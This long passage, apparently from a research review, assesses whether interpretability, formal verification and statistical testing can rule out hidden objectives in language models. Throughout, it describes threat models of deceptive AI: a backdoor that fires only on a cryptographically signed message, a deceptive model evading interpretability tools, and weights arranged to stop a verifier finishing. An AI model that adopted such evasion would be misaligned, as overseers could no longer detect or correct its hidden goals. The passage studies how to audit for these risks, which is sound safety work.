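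Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept that the lists of features are incomplete. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that the negative results mostly concern tasks where researchers already know which concept they want. Other methods may be better at those tasks, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind, and auditing is one of the uses they propose. In the chocolate-loving model, for instance, the active features could lead an investigator with no prior suspicion to reward-model errors, as long as the list included the relevant feature. But an auditor can't infer anything definite from a search that finds nothing unless the list is complete, so their argument supports using sparse autoencoders to find hidden objectives but not to rule them out.

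### Tracing how features interact

Even a complete list of features would not explain how they produce an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a replacement model that substitutes 30 million features for the neurons in some of Haiku's layers. For one prompt at a time, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the answer.

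In one example, the researchers prompted Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento".

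The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also contains error nodes, which stand for the difference between Claude's real activations and those of the replacement model. These nodes influence the answer, but nobody can interpret them. The method also takes Claude's attention patterns as given. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, so a graph can show what the model did with a piece of information without showing why it used that piece.

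Insight into a quarter of prompts may be enough for someone with a particular suspicion. But it doesn't explain every part of the model, and the unexplained prompts may differ systematically from the explained ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect.

### Models built to be readable

OpenAI researchers have tried the first of the three ways to deal with superposition, which is to train a model that has less of it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced nearly all of a model's weights to be zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, so each task tends to get a compact circuit of its own. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in the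 sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python code about equally well.

One of these circuits selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. Later in the network, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position of the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task. When they froze the circuit instead, the model did much worse.

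A second circuit shows how understanding a mechanism can help an auditor find a class of failures without first seeing an error. The circuit decides whether a list in a program needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers inferred that a long list should dilute this signal and make the model choose wrongly. When they tested long lists, the full model made the mistake, as did ordinary dense models of similar ability.

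But Gao and colleagues understood these circuits only for the tasks they studied. Some of the parts respond to other things in other kinds of text. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An auditor who wanted to rule out a hidden objective would need to know what the other 32 do. Interpreting each of the three circuits took about a working day, and the researchers had chosen ones that looked simple.

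Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that their method can't fully explain the most advanced models or produce interpretable models that are as capable. They also consider the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

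*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights, which is close to what Lipton meant by decomposability. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The zeros need no explanation, so most of a sparse model might eventually be readable weight by weight, unlike the dense models in the comparison.

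As a compromise, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse counterpart to an existing dense model for one important range of situations, such as those involving deception. They have preliminary evidence that changes to a sparse counterpart carry over to the dense model. This would take far fewer resources, but somebody would have to choose the situations, and a hidden objective might appear in others. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that explaining a narrow range of inputs is not enough to support claims about safety, which have to hold for all the inputs a model receives, including unfamiliar ones.

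### Three reasonable rules

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and correctly explained every part, the enumeration form could still fail in the way Hubinger warned of, because parts that are harmless on their own could interact to cause harm.

A bank might approve mortgages by three rules. A loan must be at least $100,000, because smaller loans cost more to administer than they earn. It also can't exceed four times the applicant's yearly income or 80% of the home's value. Each rule has a respectable reason, and none refers to where applicants live. One district of the city has two kinds of applicant.

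| Applicants | Income | Home value | Most they can borrow on income | Most they can borrow on the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families buying older houses | $40,000 | $110,000 | $160,000 | $88,000 |
| Pensioners buying newer flats | $22,000 | $160,000 | $88,000 | $128,000 |

Both groups can borrow at most $88,000, which is below the minimum, so the bank rejects every applicant from the district. This happens only when all three rules apply together. Without the income rule, the pensioners could get a loan; without the rule on home values, the families could; and without the minimum, everybody could. An auditor who checked the rules one at a time or in pairs would never find the exclusion.

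Someone who worked out how the rules combine would learn that the bank lends only to people who earn at least $25,000 and are buying a home worth at least $125,000. That is the kind of explanation the comprehension form requires. Even this doesn't mention the district, so the auditor also has to know who lives there, or think of asking. The rules would also be exactly the same whether the bank had stumbled into them or had chosen them to keep the district out. (Whether an aim must be stored in some part of a model at all is a separate dispute.)

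An auditor can check every combination of three rules, but 30 million features have far too many combinations. They form about 450 trillion pairs, which a computer could check in five days at a billion checks a second. Checking all groups of three at that speed would take about 140,000 years. Most features probably have little to do with one another, so an auditor who knew which ones interact could skip nearly all of these groups. Sparse models are attractive for an audit mainly because most of their possible connections don't exist, which narrows down the features that can interact.

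### How much of a model would be enough

Nobody has explained all of a large model, so a practical version of this view would require explaining only some share of it. It isn't clear whether that share should be 90%, 99% or 99.99%. In a model with a billion weights, explaining 99.99% would leave 100,000 unexplained, and ARC's researchers could not fully explain a network with 432. The share explained also depends on what people count. In the test with artificial activations, the same autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance but less than a tenth of the features.

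One proposal avoids the need to choose a threshold. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Any mechanism for deception in the other 0.1% could do nothing, because that part would not be running. If the reduced model were still good enough to do useful research, people could use it in place of the original. They could also use it to supervise less well-understood models or to help interpret more of them.

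This works in principle, but the usual meaning of "understand" is too loose for it. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction depends on the exact strength of each feature, whereas the label describes only roughly when the feature is active, so a model that ran on the reconstruction could still use unexplained information. Gao and colleagues similarly report that some features in their own circuits carry information in their strength as well as in whether they are active. Claude's replacement model would not qualify either, because it needs the error nodes and the original attention patterns to reproduce Claude's answers.

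A stricter definition of understanding might solve this. But an explanation of 99.9% of a model would probably include a huge number of minor rules of thumb, and as with the mortgage rules, a person could find each one sensible without knowing what they do together. A superintelligent model might even hide something in the parts that people believed they understood. The more immediate objection is that no known method comes close to 99.9%, as the figures for attribution graphs and sparse models show. If a method did, the proposal would be a good one, because the unexplained part would not be run and no one would have to make a claim about it.

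### The difficulty of finding circuits

To explain how parts combine, researchers first have to find the parts that belong together. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed how hard this is for a computer. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed. The full network meets this definition, so the useful task is to find a small circuit. A network of 100 neurons has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of neurons.

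Adolfi and colleagues prove that the task is NP-complete even for a single input. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. The problem remains with shallow networks and with approximate answers, at least for the five kinds of approximation they considered.

They did find an easier task that is still useful, which is to look for a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without, rather than the smallest circuit. The full network gives the right output, and with no neurons left it presumably doesn't, so a researcher who removes neurons one at a time must reach a step at which the output changes. The circuit just before that step is sufficient, and the neuron removed next is essential to it. This takes at most one run per neuron. But the circuit may also contain any number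 of neurons that do nothing, and Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods often produce circuits of this kind.

Their proofs cover the worst case for simple layered networks, which are a component of language models. Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experiments so far count against it. Gao and colleagues tried to create such a structure deliberately in their sparse models.

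The proofs also distinguish circuits that match the network on given inputs from circuits that match it on all possible inputs. The second kind is harder to find because the search must also establish that no input makes the circuit differ from the full network. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass every test on one dataset can be wrong elsewhere. An auditor needs the second kind to rule out a hidden objective, so explaining how the parts combine requires a claim about every input, which the list of features was supposed to make unnecessary.

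## The view that a guarantee must cover every input

If ruling out a hidden objective requires a claim about every input anyway, an auditor could try to prove that claim directly, without explaining how the model works. On this view, an audit needs a worst-case guarantee. The dose limit for the million-leaf decision tree was such a guarantee, and proving it did not require anyone to understand the tree.

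The argument for this standard is that a deceptive model may misbehave only on inputs that an auditor can't produce. Suppose a model behaves well until it reads a message with a particular bank's digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with ordinary software, but only the bank has the secret key needed to create it. An auditor could send test messages for centuries without triggering the misbehavior. Olah points out that machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution of inputs. An average can't exclude a case like this one, so an auditor who wants to exclude it needs a claim about every input.

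### Hubinger's eight levels

*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* describes eight levels of transparency, which Hubinger expects to be increasingly hard to reach. The levels differ in how much of a model the tools cover and how the tools relate to training.

| | Some parts of the model | The whole model, if it isn't deceptive | The whole model, even if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
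| Inspect the finished model | 1 | 4 | (included in 7) |
| Understand how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Train the model on the tools' results and still trust them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The bottom row covers developers who use a tool to correct a model. If a tool reports that the model cares about gold coins, they might train the model until the report changes. The model may then have stopped caring about gold coins, or it may still care about them in a way the tool no longer detects. Tools at levels 3, 6 and 8 would have to rule out the second possibility.

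The tools at levels 4 and 5 are reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, and they can't establish whether a model is deceptive. An auditor whose level 4 tool found nothing therefore wouldn't know whether the tool was reliable on that model.

Level 6 offers a way around this, which Hubinger calls precursor checking. Developers look for something that deception requires and train it away before the model becomes deceptive. His example is long-term planning. If a model can't deceive its trainers without long-term plans, and developers can make sure that it has none, they never need to recognise deception itself. The method fails if a model can become deceptive without that precursor. Hubinger mentions that a model with short-term plans might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act much like one with long-term plans. Even so, he would start to believe at level 6 that solving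 alignment is within reach.

Hubinger thinks level 7 is harder than level 6 because people might learn to follow the small steps by which training changes a model, while a deceptive model could be as clever as the people who examine it. It could evade their tools without knowing what they are, by deciding to behave well until something very strange happens and to reconsider everything then. Hubinger compares this to people who learn to think in ways that beat a lie detector. He suspects that only someone who understands how a deceptive model was trained could make worst-case claims about it, because they could see it plan its evasion during training. That is why the table has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model, which he expects to be just as hard.

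He suspects this but doesn't demonstrate it, and his suspicion concerns properties that people recognise when they see them. Properties that can be written as formulas are different, because a network's outputs follow from its weights by arithmetic. A correct proof about that arithmetic holds however the model was trained, even if the model is deceptive.

### What a verifier does

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated condition. For a network *f*, the condition usually has the form "for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is safe", where the auditor defines both *X* and "safe" mathematically. Software called a verifier then proves the condition, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

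A network with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* from −1 to 2

Suppose an output above 1.5 would be unsafe. The method that needs the least compute tracks only the smallest and largest value each neuron can have. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

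This is correct but too wide to prove safety. For the output to be 2, the first neuron must be at 2, which requires *x* = 2, and the second must be at 0, which requires *x* to be at most 1. Both can't be true at once, but the method misses this because it doesn't track that the two neurons receive the same *x*. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that approximations of this kind can make "stupid mistakes", though they work well in practice.

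An exact method splits the range at the points where a neuron switches on or off:

- For *x* from −1 to 0, both neurons are off and *f*(*x*) = 0.
- For *x* from 0 to 1, only the first neuron is on and *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- For *x* from 1 to 2, both neurons are on and *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore [0, 1], and the network is safe. But each additional neuron can double the number of on/off patterns, so checking a network with *n* neurons may require up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases.

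Modern verifiers try to avoid most of this splitting by bounding each neuron's output between straight lines. From −1 to 2, ReLU(*x*) is never above ⅔(*x* + 1), and ReLU(*x* − 1) is never below ⅔(*x* − 1). If the verifier subtracts the second line from the first, the *x* terms cancel, and *f*(*x*) can be at most 4/3. This proves, without any splitting, that the network never exceeds 1.5. Proving a limit of 1.2 would still require one split. If the verifier considers *x* below 1 and *x* above 1 separately, the second neuron is off in the first case and on in the second, which makes the limit easy to prove.

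No method is likely to avoid the doubling for every network. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, the same obstacle that Adolfi and colleagues met in the search for circuits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the annual competition for verifiers that illustrates the difficulty by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values for up to 100 variables that together satisfy a list of conditions. The network gives a certain output only for inputs that solve the puzzle, so proving that it never gives this output means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has found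 a method that is.

Another benchmark in the competition is more worrying for an audit. Its designers take a network and a property and produce a second network that computes exactly the same outputs but makes the property harder to verify. A deceptive model couldn't make a verifier prove something false, but its weights might be arranged to keep the verifier from finishing.

### Aircraft that must not collide

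Formal verification has worked well on small networks with clearly defined tasks. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had trained the networks to replace a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had already tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that this can't rule out errors between the tested points.

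Katz and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, none of the 42 networks they checked outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four. This took 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> on/off patterns possible for 300 neurons. They found that Reluplex often needed to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

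Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Engineers can use a single violation like this to retrain the network. The proofs, however, cover every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated range, including those that no simulation had tried. An auditor of such a system could therefore determine whether any input in that range triggers forbidden advice.

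### How far verification has come

Verifiers have since become much faster. The competition's organisers now allow 116 seconds for each of the aircraft queries, some of which originally took days. In 2026, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

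The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The queries about it concern whether its answer for a particular picture could change if someone altered between one and all of the picture's 150,528 pixel values, not whether it classifies every possible picture correctly. Language models are built from transformers, and those in the competition's transformer benchmark are far smaller, with about 70,000 weights. The benchmark's designers gave them few layers because transformers are hard to verify.

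The main obstacle to proving something about every text is that texts can't be usefully grouped into blocks of similar inputs, rather than that there are so many of them. There are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far fewer than the variants of a single VGGNet picture, which number about 10<sup>71,800</sup> if each pixel value may stay the same or move one step up or down. A verifier can treat these variants as a single block because they lie close together and small changes in the input usually have small effects on the neurons. In a text, replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, and a block large enough to contain every possible token at every position would give bounds too wide for these methods to prove anything useful.

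Even a finished proof depends on the program that produced it. Verifiers can have bugs, and rounding can change the result when a value is close to a limit. The organisers marked 94 results from one of the leading verifiers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, but only one from α,β-CROWN. Two researchers made the runner-up, Vibecheck, by having an AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code over two months. Vibecheck isn't on the organisers' list of tools with incorrect results.

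Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to supply a proof with it. Such proofs would matter for audits that rely on AI, because the auditor wouldn't have to trust an AI assistant if a simple, trusted program could check its proof.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

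Most of these verifiers use only the network's structure and weights, with no explanation of what the network does. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation can make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention component, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64<sup>4</sup> possible inputs, or about 17 million, few enough for a computer to try them all. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of them.

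The researchers first worked out how the models do this. The attention component gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number, so the largest number dominates. The model then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They used this explanation to design 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Each consists of a calculation on a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model of this type, the result can't be higher than the true accuracy. Wherever the proof doesn't use the exact details of the model, it has to assume the worst. Three of the proofs show what the explanation gains and what it costs:

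| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs that stand in for the rest | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof relies on sequences with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and possibly one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is correct on the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also correct on those that mix them. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The shortest proof saves even more work by grouping many small numbers, because the model gives them little attention, and assuming the worst case for the group.

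The guarantee shrinks because the explanation is slightly wrong. It treats attention as depending only on a number's size, but attention in the real models deviates slightly from this. When a model's attention matched the explanation more closely, a proof of the same length tended to give a higher guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading explanations with such proofs because explanations that are both accurate and simple score higher.

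If a computer can try every input, an auditor can guarantee a model's behavior without understanding the model. When there are too many inputs to try, the proof has to be shorter, and the shorter proofs in this experiment required an explanation of the model. An auditor who seeks a guarantee to avoid explaining every part of a model may therefore still have to explain much of it.

The guarantees are also far too weak to exclude a hidden objective. A model guaranteed to be right on at least 95.3% of inputs could do anything on the remaining 790,000. Small errors in an explanation can weaken a guarantee further. The calculation that determines attention multiplies four tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became worthless, although the real error was tiny. They suspect that there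 is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their models had only one layer, compared with dozens in language models.

### Writing down the property

Even if verifiers could handle a full-sized language model, the auditor would still have to state what they should prove, and nobody can yet write "the model deliberately deceives people" as a condition on its outputs. The same output, "the bridge is safe", is a lie if the model has worked out that the bridge is unsafe, a mistake if it has miscalculated, and neither if a character in a story is speaking. A definition of deception would therefore have to mention what the model has worked out, which requires a way to read that from the activations. Olah would be content to exclude only "deliberate" failures, which might make the task slightly easier, but he says it is very unclear how to capture them.

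A specification can be wrong even when its vocabulary is simple. One property that Katz and colleagues wrote for the aircraft networks was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached a result. The researchers later decided that the property was wrong and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The engineers could tell because they knew what good advice looks like, but an auditor with a flawed definition of deception might have no such standard to check it against.

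One option is to let a second network define the property. A benchmark in the competition does this for a network that generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. No formula describes what a car 20 metres away looks like, so the verifier checks whether a second network's estimate of the distance in the picture matches the requested one. An auditor could train a network to recognise deceptive answers and try to prove that no input makes the model produce an answer that this network flags. The proof would not rule out deceptive answers that the second network fails to recognise, and a model trained to satisfy the property might learn to produce those answers.

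Another way is to prove something narrower. The competition includes two small networks that classify sentences, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers took such questions, generated paraphrases with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, the verifier has to prove that the small network correctly classifies all of the infinitely many points in a box around the paraphrases. But a new paraphrase might fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover what a chatbot would reply. The designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems, which is sensible, though the guarantee doesn't cover the larger system's aims.

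### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need to define deception. It proposes a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, whatever goes on inside the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

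In a chemical plant, for example, the world model might consist of equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification might set a maximum pressure. An AI controller could still pursue a hidden objective, but not through any actions that take the pressure above the limit. If the equations are right, the guarantee would rule out one kind of harm, which may be what matters to the plant's operator, but it wouldn't show that the controller has no hidden objective.

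Critics have focused on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how well the symbols match the world. He doubts that anyone will soon have good enough models for the threats that worry people most. For instance, a proof about a pathogen's effects would need a mathematical account of the human body that biologists don't have.

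Supporters can accept that proofs are about models, since Dalrymple and colleagues claim only a guarantee relative to the world model. Engineers rely on the same kind of guarantee when they calculate whether a bridge will stand. A guarantee can also limit the probability of harm, so the world model can include uncertainty about its predictions. These are good replies for a chemical plant, where people have long tested the equations. They help much less with a chatbot, because its effects depend on how millions of people respond to what they read, and no one has equations for that. The proposal therefore offers more to someone designing a system for a limited task than to an auditor handed a general-purpose model.

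### Settling for a small probability

For the low-probability reading of a denial, a limit on how often the model misbehaves is enough, and the simplest limit comes from testing alone. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on inputs from some distribution, and an auditor draws *n* inputs from it independently. The probability that all *n* are clean is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, the auditor can set this probability to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

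*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model misbehaved in more than three conversations per million, an auditor who tested a million conversations would have a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If all million are clean, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in at most three per million.

This requires no knowledge of the model's workings, but it takes a very large number of tests. For a service with a billion conversations a month, a limit of three per million still allows up to 3,000 incidents a month. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would require three billion test conversations with no misbehaviour. The calculation also assumes that someone would recognise misbehaviour in any of them and that the test inputs come from the same distribution as real use. The model triggered by a bank's signature would pass all three billion tests and could still misbehave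 the first day the bank sent it a message.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of ARC compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a small language model gives a particular next token the highest probability. They studied cases where this happens too rarely for ordinary sampling to measure.

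Importance sampling means searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, sampling them more often than they normally occur, and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one text in a billion triggers the output. If an auditor samples from an altered distribution in which one text in ten contains the phrase, each hit should count as only a hundred-millionth of a hit. If the auditor runs the model on 1,000 of these texts and gets 100 hits, the estimate is one in a billion, which is correct.

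The other kind of method, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that triggers the output. The researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the numbers from which the model calculates its final probabilities, and fits a distribution to them. The estimate is the share of this distribution in the region where the rare output would have the highest probability. The method can give an estimate even if no recorded case came near that region.

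Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. That is unfortunate for audits, because importance sampling works only if the search finds the trigger, and the argument for worst-case guarantees began with triggers that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton argue that stronger worst-case guarantees will need new methods.

ARC has since tried to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights without running samples, as in its work on the tiny *AlgZoo* networks. Gross and colleagues similarly suggest that their proofs could assume typical behaviour, rather than the worst case, for whatever remains unexplained. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1, their sum could be as high as 100, but if they are independent it will usually be within about 10 of zero. Independence is a reasonable assumption for ordinary noise in a network. But a hidden objective might consist of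 many small contributions that push in the same direction on a particular input, and the assumption would then fail in the case the auditor cares about.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere took a more practical route in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a question has some probability of producing a harmful answer even if every answer seen so far has been harmless. Two sets of 1,000 questions might both produce only harmless answers in a test, even though the riskiest question has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harmful answer in one set and a one-in-a-billion chance in the other. The 3/*n* rule treats the two sets alike. Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities and measured how the highest ones rise as the number of questions grows. The rise was regular enough to forecast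 the risk for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis or seeking power.

Hydrologists use similar mathematics to estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. The method works when the extreme case is a larger version of ordinary ones. A developer who fears that one user in a hundred million will persuade a chatbot to give dangerous advice has good reason to use it, since many other users will have partly succeeded. But a secret trigger may have no such near misses. The model that waits for the bank's signature could have almost no chance of misbehaving on any other message, however similar, so the method would forecast that the model is safe.

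## The view that an audit needs a known detection rate

Supporters of the fourth position accept that no method available today can exclude a secret trigger in a large language model, whether the auditor relies on simulation, explanation, proof or statistics. They want auditors to combine several imperfect tests and measure how often the combination catches flaws planted on purpose. Doctors judge a screening test in a similar way, by trying it on patients whose diagnosis they already know.

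A detection rate means little on its own, because an audit that flagged every model would have a rate of 100%. Researchers therefore also need to audit some clean models and count the false alarms.

Combining tests helps only if they fail on different models. Suppose three tests each miss 40% of flawed models. If their misses are independent, a flawed model gets past all three with probability 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or 6.4%. If they all miss the same models, the figure stays at 40%. Combining tests also adds false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of clean models, again independently, an auditor who acts on any single flag will suspect about 27% of clean models.

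### Nanda's case against high reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now argues, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to provide such safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of "highly reliable".

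Nanda used to accept the argument that people have to look inside a deceptive AI because it can produce whatever outputs they want to see, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He still agrees that it can fake its outputs, but he now thinks that people who reject black-box methods on these grounds are applying a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Superposition makes a network's features hard to separate, and the best tools for separating them have errors of their own. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but to prove that it has no circuit for deception, they would have to know that they hadn't missed one. These problems would remain even if models couldn't disguise their internal workings.

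He also finds it implausible that any method could make someone highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across a range of unpredictable situations. With superintelligence, people would also have to anticipate how a system far more capable than they are might evade their plans.

Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, and that they could, for example, inspect every entry of a sparse autoencoder in detail.

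He recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences, which would make deception harder and riskier for an AI but would not guarantee its detection. He includes interpretability because its errors should be less correlated with those of black-box tests. He expects the portfolio to be most useful for systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous but not superintelligent, since these should be much easier to evaluate than superintelligent ones.

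Several of the black-box methods he finds promising go well beyond asking a model questions. An auditor can have another AI read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, or can edit that text so the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. Auditors can ask many copies of the model the same questions, without letting the copies coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They can also train the model to be more forthcoming, or set traps that would tempt a deceptive model to act.

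In the discussion under Nanda's post, one reader objects that black-box methods may look better in research than they will in practice. Researchers put little effort into training the outputs of their test models, while companies work hard to make a released chatbot sound friendly. The internals of a released chatbot might therefore be more revealing than its outputs, even if the reverse is true in the laboratory. Another reader expects future models to reason in a form that people can't read, which would remove the chain of thought as a source of evidence. Nanda agrees in principle that training pressure is a problem, but says he chose methods he thinks could work despite it.

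### Amodei's hope for a brain scan

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the essay that prompted Nanda's post. He compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking someone whether they are a terrorist: the answer may be worth something, but nobody should rely on it. He wants a check-up like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

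Amodei concedes that there is a long way to go. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If Sonnet contains a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

Amodei values interpretability because it can serve as an independent check, as long as developers don't train the model on its results. Training may reward a model for appearing aligned, so tests of its behaviour measure something that training has already shaped. He also warns against using interpretability too often during one training run, because each change developers make in response leaks a little information about the test into the training.

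Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than their titles suggest. "High probability" and "most problems" describe a detection rate, and neither promises proof. They disagree about how high the rate can get, how soon, and whether interpretability deserves a special place among the tests. By the end of 2025, Nanda had moved further from the ambition of a full scan. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how his team stopped trying to understand models completely and turned to work whose value it can test on concrete tasks.

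### Checking for one thing at a time

One way to make interpretability testable is to look for a single property. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. If *a* is the list of activations at some point in the network, the probe computes

*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. To build a probe for lying, a researcher records activations while the model lies and while it answers honestly. A program then chooses *w* and *b* so that *s* is high for the lies and low for the honest answers. The researcher tries the probe on further labelled answers. If it flags 90 of 100 lies and 5 of 100 honest answers, those are its detection rate and its false alarm rate for lies of that kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls probes simple and boring but says that they work, and describes himself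 as a big convert.

A targeted check like this doesn't need the complete list of features that an audit by enumeration requires. A probe can work while almost all of the network remains unexplained, and the researcher can count the probe's mistakes.

To build a probe, somebody has to name the property it should detect and supply labelled examples of it. A probe built from lies about geography might not respond when a model conceals a flaw in its own code. The dose check on the decision tree also needs a named property, but it gives a proof, whereas a probe has a measured error rate. Finding a hidden objective that nobody has thought of requires a more open-ended search. To measure how well such a search works, researchers have to hide something and let others look for it.

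### Making sure there is something to find

An auditing game needs a model whose objective the organisers know. This is hard to arrange because developers can train a model to show a behaviour without knowing what aim, if any, it has acquired. The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that favours chocolate might have learned a list of habits rather than an objective. Anthropic counts a model as having an objective only if it behaves consistently with that objective across many settings, including some absent from its training.

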